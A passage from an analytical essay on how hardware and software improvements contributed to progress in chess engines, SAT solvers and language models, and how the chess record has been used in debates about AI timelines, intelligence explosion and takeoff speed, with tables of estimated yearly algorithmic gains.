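One proposed reason for the lag at the 1995 level is that pruning saves proportionally less in a small search. With ideal move ordering, alpha-beta cuts a plain search of 10,000 positions on the slow machine to about 100, a hundredfold saving, and a search of 10 billion on the fast machine to about 100,000, a hundred-thousandfold saving. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring research progress, makes the general point that an innovation can save proportionally more on larger applications, which makes it hard to define a single number for software efficiency.

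In signal processing, the fast Fourier transform splits a signal into frequencies and reduces the work for N values from about N² steps to about N × log₂N. This saves a factor of 4 for 16 values and about 1,170 for 16,384 values. Richards (2004), in *The Second Path*, expressed such savings in years of hardware progress. If hardware speed doubles every 18 months, it would take 3 years to match the smaller saving and 15 to match the larger.

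In the SAT competitions, too, solving times fell faster for harder problems, by 24% a year for those that had taken more than 100 seconds and 9% for those that had taken less than a second. Part of this difference may be chance, since a problem that took unusually long in one competition will tend to be solved faster in the next. Among randomly generated problems, Grace found the same pattern for the easier part of each group but not for the harder part.

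The chess evidence is mixed. Quiescence search cut the computation needed several hundredfold even in shallow searches, and Hitech gained 263 rating points on unchanged hardware. Stockfish 8's estimated rating on a 1995 Pentium implies that the slow machines could have played much better than they did. Small searches may limit how much computation software can save at a given level of play, but that doesn't explain why programmers took two decades to find the methods that raised the level.

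### Tuning for the machines of the day

Software's adaptation to bigger computers, which Christiano wanted to isolate, could also explain part of the lag. In a later forum discussion that mhull quoted in *harware vs software advances*, a participant expected new programs to do relatively better in games with two hours for 40 moves than in blitz. He added that some of them might not run on old machines because their tables would not fit in memory.

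The SAT experiment contains a possible example. MapleSat19, the winner of the 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the modern computer, more than any other solver. On the 1999 machine it solved 77, while Glucose, an older design, solved 106. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation but suspected MapleSat19's data structures, its rules for learning and restarting, and heavy tuning for modern hardware. CaDiCal, which came second in the same competition, solved 98 on the old machine, so new solvers do not always do badly on old hardware.

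To the extent that tuning explains the lag, software progress was not slow. Programmers were improving play on the computers of their own time, and a test at the 1995 level measures only part of that improvement.

### Testing takes computing power

Small improvements are hard to detect because chess results are noisy. If a third of the games end in draws, the sampling error of a score is about 41 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of games. Measuring a gain that is twice its sampling error takes about 130 games for an improvement of 50 Elo points, 13,000 for 5 points and 80,000 for 2 points.

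At ten minutes a game, 13,000 games take one computer three months, so a programmer in 1995 could test only a few such changes a year on a PC. A machine 100 times as fast can play the same number of games, searching as many positions per move, in less than a day. Some software progress therefore had to wait for hardware fast enough to measure it, and experiments that only swap engines and computers will not show this dependence.

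Slow testing can explain why engines of the 1990s lacked hundreds of small adjustments, but it explains less well why any single large idea arrived late. Null-move pruning and quiescence search each improved play enough for the gain to show up in a few hundred games, and programmers could also check them on collections of test positions.

### Money and a shared plan

Shaw and Richards (2004), in *Sustaining the Exponential Growth of Embedded DSP Capability*, say that chip-makers worked towards a common industry roadmap, which set out what each generation of technology had to achieve. They describe algorithm research as equally diverse but without such a clear common vision. They also estimate that every three years, research and development costs doubled for hardware and grew by a factor of 1.11 for algorithms. Over thirty years, these rates compound to about 1,000-fold and 2.8-fold.

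The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the hardware figure is the cost of building a state-of-the-art chip factory, while the algorithm figure is only the growth of engineers' salaries. Richards estimated annual spending on signal-processing algorithms at about $2.8 billion by multiplying the 18,500 members of a professional society by $150,000, which assumes that every member worked on algorithms full-time. Rising factory costs also show that each hardware improvement was becoming more expensive, which Shaw and Richards took as a reason to invest more in algorithms.

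Money is still a plausible reason for a lag in chess, where the imbalance between spending on hardware and on software was probably greater. People who bought computers for other purposes paid for the development of faster processors, which chess programmers got almost free. Only chess players and a few sponsors paid for better chess programs.

Open-source engines later gave chess programmers something like a common plan. In an interview quoted by Grace, Robert Houdart, who wrote Houdini, said that two decades earlier a programmer had to invent every part of an engine from nothing. He credited two open engines, Stockfish and IPPOLIT, with much of Houdini's strength. Grace found no burst of progress in the ratings up to 2013 to support the idea that sharing speeds up improvement. The large software gain that followed fits the idea better, although Stockfish's testing system and neural networks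 arrived in the same period.

### Irregular progress

Another possible reason for a lag is that algorithms, according to Shaw and Richards, improve in unpredictable jumps. They say a good algorithm remains useful for ten years or more, and a chip for three years or less. *Estimating Idea Production* also allows for sudden jumps in its statistical model, because measurements of software efficiency contain them and leaving them out can bias the results.

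The chess record supports this only in part. AI Impacts found a steady rise on the Swedish list, which counts against it, but those ratings also reflect faster computers, which would smooth out the jumps from software. On another list with fixed hardware and time limits, two new versions of Rybka produced large jumps in 2006 and 2008, while twelve other changes at the top of the list made little difference.

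Irregular progress need not be slow on average, so it is a poor explanation for a lag that lasted two decades. But it makes measurements over short periods unreliable. A forecaster who extrapolated from the ratings of 2009 to 2013 would have expected almost no software progress, but a 32-fold gain followed over the next eight years.

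## What the chess record has been used to argue about AI forecasts

Chess has one of the longest records of machine performance of any field, with program ratings and computer speeds going back to the 1950s. Some writers have used this record to argue that AI will improve only gradually, and others to argue that growth in computing power is the best basis for forecasting AI.

### Exponential inputs and a straight line

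In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to question the idea of an intelligence explosion. He was writing on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, which would "unquestionably" set off such an explosion. Felten pointed out that chess ratings had risen in almost a straight line for over thirty years, while computing power and the performance of algorithms grew exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, he reasoned, exponential improvement in the designer leads to only linear improvement in its designs. The growth rate of intelligence I would then be proportional to its logarithm:

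dI/dT ∝ log I

Intelligence would grow roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. As T goes from 10 to 100, T log T rises about 20-fold, while a quantity that doubles every 10 units of time rises about 500-fold.

Readers objected that the straight line comes from the choice of scale. Replacing the Elo rating with its exponential gives a scale that predicts the same results, but on which the historical gain of 50 points a year becomes growth of 33% a year. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten accepted that the two scales are mathematically equivalent, but preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before this debate about AI. One reader, Sami Liedes, replied that games only establish which player is better, so any numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten thought this was arguably right for chess but not for tasks with a natural measure, such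 as the share of images a system labels wrongly.

Neither scale shows whether an intelligence explosion would happen, because that depends on how much faster a better machine can improve its successor. If chess engines wrote their own successors and each 60-point gain doubled the speed of that work, each further 60 points would take half as long as the last, and ratings would shoot up. If each gain made the work only 1% faster, ratings would rise in an almost straight line. The chess record can't show which case is right, because people wrote the engines. AlphaZero's self-play comes closest to a machine improving its successor, but it adjusts only the network's parameters, not the training method, which programmers wrote.

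Felten also expected ratings to level off within a few years. He took Regan's estimate of about 3600 for perfect play and guessed that AlphaZero was already at about 3500. Stockfish's large gains since then are evidence against that prediction. Even if draws compress ratings near perfect play, better programs can keep reducing the computing power needed to play at a given level.

Thompson and colleagues drew a different lesson from the same pattern. An extra unit of computing power has only a tiny effect, but computing power grew so fast in the fields they studied, by 38% to 145% a year, that it was the main source of improvement. They worry about what would happen if that growth stopped. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues more broadly that predictions of rapid self-improvement rest on growth assumptions with too little support. The chess record is consistent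 with his scepticism, but it contains no example of the self-improvement feedback those predictions describe.

### The debate of 2021

In December 2021 the chess experiments became part of a dispute over whether computing power can be used at all to predict when transformative AI will arrive. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, had estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that transforms society, using the human brain and biological evolution as reference points. Her method resembles forecasting the computing power needed for superhuman chess, with the brain as the reference machine. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, her report gave a 10% chance of such an AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

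Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected this approach. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. He argued that AI would differ from a brain as much in how it uses computation as in how it uses energy.

In the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman defended forecasts based on computing power. He wrote that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour in AI had grown by only a few. He cited the chess experiments Christiano had commissioned and several other studies as evidence that hardware had driven more of the improvement than software, especially if software gains that depend on better hardware count as hardware gains.

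Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, replied that holding labour constant doesn't hold algorithms constant, because a fixed number of researchers keeps making discoveries. She also asked whether old methods could match new ones with any reasonable amount of extra computing power, such as whether alpha-beta search could equal DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, or whether an early chatbot like ELIZA could compete with GPT-3.

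Mark Xu answered that every algorithm improves with more computing power only over a certain range, beyond which its returns fall steeply. New algorithms may be only modestly better within the old range, but they keep improving beyond it. He therefore counted most of the gain as hardware progress, although new algorithms made it possible. Kosoy doubted that one smooth relation between computing power and performance would hold across very different algorithms.

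Chess supports part of Xu's account, since fixed engines gain less from each successive doubling in speed. But the software gain at the old level of play was larger than his tentative guess of about tenfold. His assumption that computing power grows faster than algorithms improve holds at the playing strength of 1995 but fails for 2013 to 2021. Crediting the shared gain to hardware is an accounting choice that helps a forecaster only if somebody reliably finds the new algorithm soon after computers are fast enough to use it.

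Charlie Steiner, another participant, drew a different conclusion from Hippke's tests. If AI in general converts computing power into performance as poorly as a fixed chess engine does, then falling hardware prices don't show that hardware is the main source of progress. By eye, he proposed a rough formula, leaving out all constants:

rating = log(log C) + t

Here C is computing power and t is time. If C grows exponentially, log C is proportional to t, so hardware adds 1/t per unit of time and software adds 1. Hardware therefore adds more until t = 1, when software overtakes it. Steiner presented this as a guess. The measured decline in points per doubling fits the hardware term, but nobody has shown that software adds a constant number of rating points a year.

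Shulman objected that new algorithms also work badly on old hardware, which would support Christiano's view that much software work is adapting to bigger computers. Steiner replied that modern Stockfish beats historical engines with the same resources unless the computer is too old to hold it in memory. Hippke's estimates for old Pentiums support Steiner on chess. But the solver that won the 2019 SAT competition did poorly on a 1999 computer, which supports Shulman, so whether new algorithms work badly on old hardware probably depends on the field.

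Christiano added his estimate for the 1995 championship and applied it to AI takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to much more capable systems. He wrote that a chess project that had travelled back in time with 20 years of software progress could have matched the leader with a fiftieth of the computing power. If computing power doubled every 18 months, a rival relying on hardware alone would catch up in about eight and a half years. This suggests a limit on how far ahead a project could get with secret ideas, but the limit applies at the playing strength of 1995. Stockfish 8's advantage over older programs was much larger near Kasparov's level, so a project with advanced software might be much further ahead at higher levels of performance.

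### Whether chess is a typical case

The main objection to all these arguments is that progress in chess was unusually steady, so extending the trend worked better there than it might elsewhere. Chess also has fixed rules, complete information and a clear result, and engines can play thousands of test games overnight. A commenter on Felten's post similarly argued that success at board games does not carry over to picking stocks or managing a company.

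The objection is a good reason not to expect other fields to progress as steadily as chess. It applies less to the engine-swapping experiments, which do not assume a steady trend. Their central finding, that the software gain depends on the level of performance, also appears in image recognition.

Researchers at OpenAI found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, showed that estimates made this way can vary about tenfold with the chosen level of accuracy. Better algorithms seem to matter little at an easy level, which an old method can reach with more computing power, but they seem to explain nearly all the progress at a difficult level, where the old method may need an almost unlimited amount. Christiano found the same reversal between the 1995 and 2015 levels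 of chess.

Epoch's analysis attributes about 45% of progress in image recognition to computing power, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. It uses Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have changed. In the earlier example of two engines and two computers, hardware contributed 400 or 600 of the 900 points, depending on the order, so its Shapley share is 500. This average is a single figure, but it still depends on the level of performance.

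### Language models and larger computers

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now the main subject of AI forecasts. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 230 systems and estimated that the training compute needed for a given performance fell to about a third each year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify which inventions produced this gain.

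They began with ablations, in which they trained small models with and without each improvement and measured how much computation each version needed to reach a fixed loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Most improvements cut the computation by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements cut it about eightfold compared with the LSTM, an older design, although multiplying the separate gains gives almost 22-fold.

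Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes and compared LSTMs with the Transformer, the design introduced in 2017 that nearly all leading language models use. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a loss that small models could reach easily, and a 29th to reach a lower loss. A Transformer without the later improvements got better with size at almost the same rate as a modern one, so those improvements reduced the computation needed by a roughly constant factor.

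The two designs' losses fall as different powers of the training compute C. If the LSTM's reducible loss (the part that better training can remove) falls as C^(−a) and the Transformer's as C^(−b), with b larger than a, the computation saved by switching grows as

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

This function plays the same role as S(R) in Christiano's two matches. An invention, like a search rule adapted to fast machines, can save little on a small computer and a lot on a large one.

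Gundlach and colleagues estimate that software progress since 2012 yields a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 compute levels. Switching to an early form of the Transformer contributed 352-fold, and dividing computation better between model size and training text contributed another 3.7-fold. Both changes help more in larger training runs, and together they account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. For small training runs, the gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold the researchers allow for ten years of hardware progress. Software progress therefore exceeds hardware progress only at large scale, as in chess.

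The estimate depends on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, and the 2023 figure is for 1.3 × 10^22, about five orders of magnitude more. A small error in either exponent would greatly change the result, and better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The chess evidence is firmer because Hippke and the Stockfish project ran engines at many of the relevant speeds, although some of the chess factors are also extrapolated.

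Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage of modern Transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as training runs get larger, while the same sequence of models has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary Transformer. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), argues that much of the threefold yearly estimate comes from this effect. He estimates that improvements to the core algorithms since the Transformer came to less than tenfold from 2018 to 2026, or about 30% a year. He connects this with Christiano's view that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. He admits that he has no experience training language models.

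Better training data also reduces the computation needed, but chess before neural networks offers little guidance on how much. In *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained models using combinations of designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, newer data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years. They expect some design improvements to matter more in larger models and data quality to matter less.

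### How fast the software improves

In a February 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho collected estimates of how much less training compute language models need each year to reach the same capability. The table also includes the two figures from experiments.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, 2026 | 1.57x | 1.49x–1.65x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | – |
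| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 1.5x–64x |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3x | 2x–40x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 2x–50x |
| Ho's own guess, 2026 | 10x | 2x–50x |
| Scher, 2025 | 16x | 2x–200x, around a preferred guess of 20x |

The narrow range in the first row covers only the measurement error in small experiments. Most of the higher figures come from observing published models. One method is to pick a level of capability and track how little training compute later models needed to reach it. With few models at each level, the results can be absurd. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain each month would compound over a year to 5^12, or about 240 million.

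The other method fits an equation for compute, capability and time to many models at once. Ho's version assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could seriously bias the result, and Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of his estimate.

Some of the measured gain also comes from uncounted computation. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, but it depended on the original already being trained. Stockfish's first neural networks were similarly trained on positions that its hand-written engine had evaluated.

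These estimates also matter for Felten's question about self-improvement. In the usual model, as Ho describes it, the outcome depends on how much software efficiency rises when cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, automated researchers could set off an explosion, and published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Faster software progress makes an explosion more likely in this model. But if much of the progress came from larger training runs, using the model means crediting researchers with gains that came from computing power. Ho leans against an explosion but doesn't rule it out.

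### The tenfold requirement applied to AI training

The table is for an AI capability that needs ten times the training compute of today's best system. The middle column assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year, somewhat faster than the 4.1-fold that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models. The last column assumes that spending stays fixed while computing gets cheaper, so the same budget buys 30% more of it each year.

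| Software gain per year | Years, compute growing 5x a year | Years, compute growing 1.3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 8.8 |
| 1.57x | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| 3x | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 6x | 0.68 | 1.1 |
| 50x | 0.42 | 0.55 |

With compute growing fivefold a year, the full range of software assumptions changes the forecast date by only one year. Ten years of that growth would supply almost ten million times the compute even without better software, so a ten-year horizon makes little sense for a tenfold requirement unless growth slows sharply. Most of the fivefold growth comes from spending, however. If budgets stopped rising, the expected wait would be almost nine years assuming no software progress, and less than two assuming a threefold yearly software gain.

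The last column is probably too optimistic, because the formula treats hardware and software as independent. A gain of 63% a year relative to LSTMs, with compute growing 4.1-fold a year, implies that the advantage rises about 2.2-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. If compute grew by only 30% a year, the advantage would grow by about 10% a year. A forecast that assumes less spending on compute would therefore also need to assume a smaller software gain.

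If the reference algorithm for the tenfold requirement is a present-day Transformer, the requirement already accounts for the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs, and growth in that advantage doesn't bring the target any closer. Only new inventions or better data reduce the requirement, so a developer who expects neither should use the row with no software gain, whatever the historical rate of software progress was.

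Training compute has not grown steadily at every laboratory either. An article in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model. The computation a model uses to answer questions also matters. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained the equivalent of about ten times the training compute on some benchmarks. That change alone would meet the whole requirement for those tasks, though each answer would take more computation.

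The factor of ten is the least certain input. A chess forecaster could take Kasparov's rating as the target and measure how many points each doubling of computing power added. In the 2021 debate, Kosoy asked whether there was a "real life elo" on which to compare algorithms with humans. Epoch now combines benchmark results into a single index for language models, but it compares the models with each other rather than with humans, as a list of engine ratings does. Without an agreed human level on such a scale, nobody can calculate the compute gap for general AI as the Deep Thought team did for chess.
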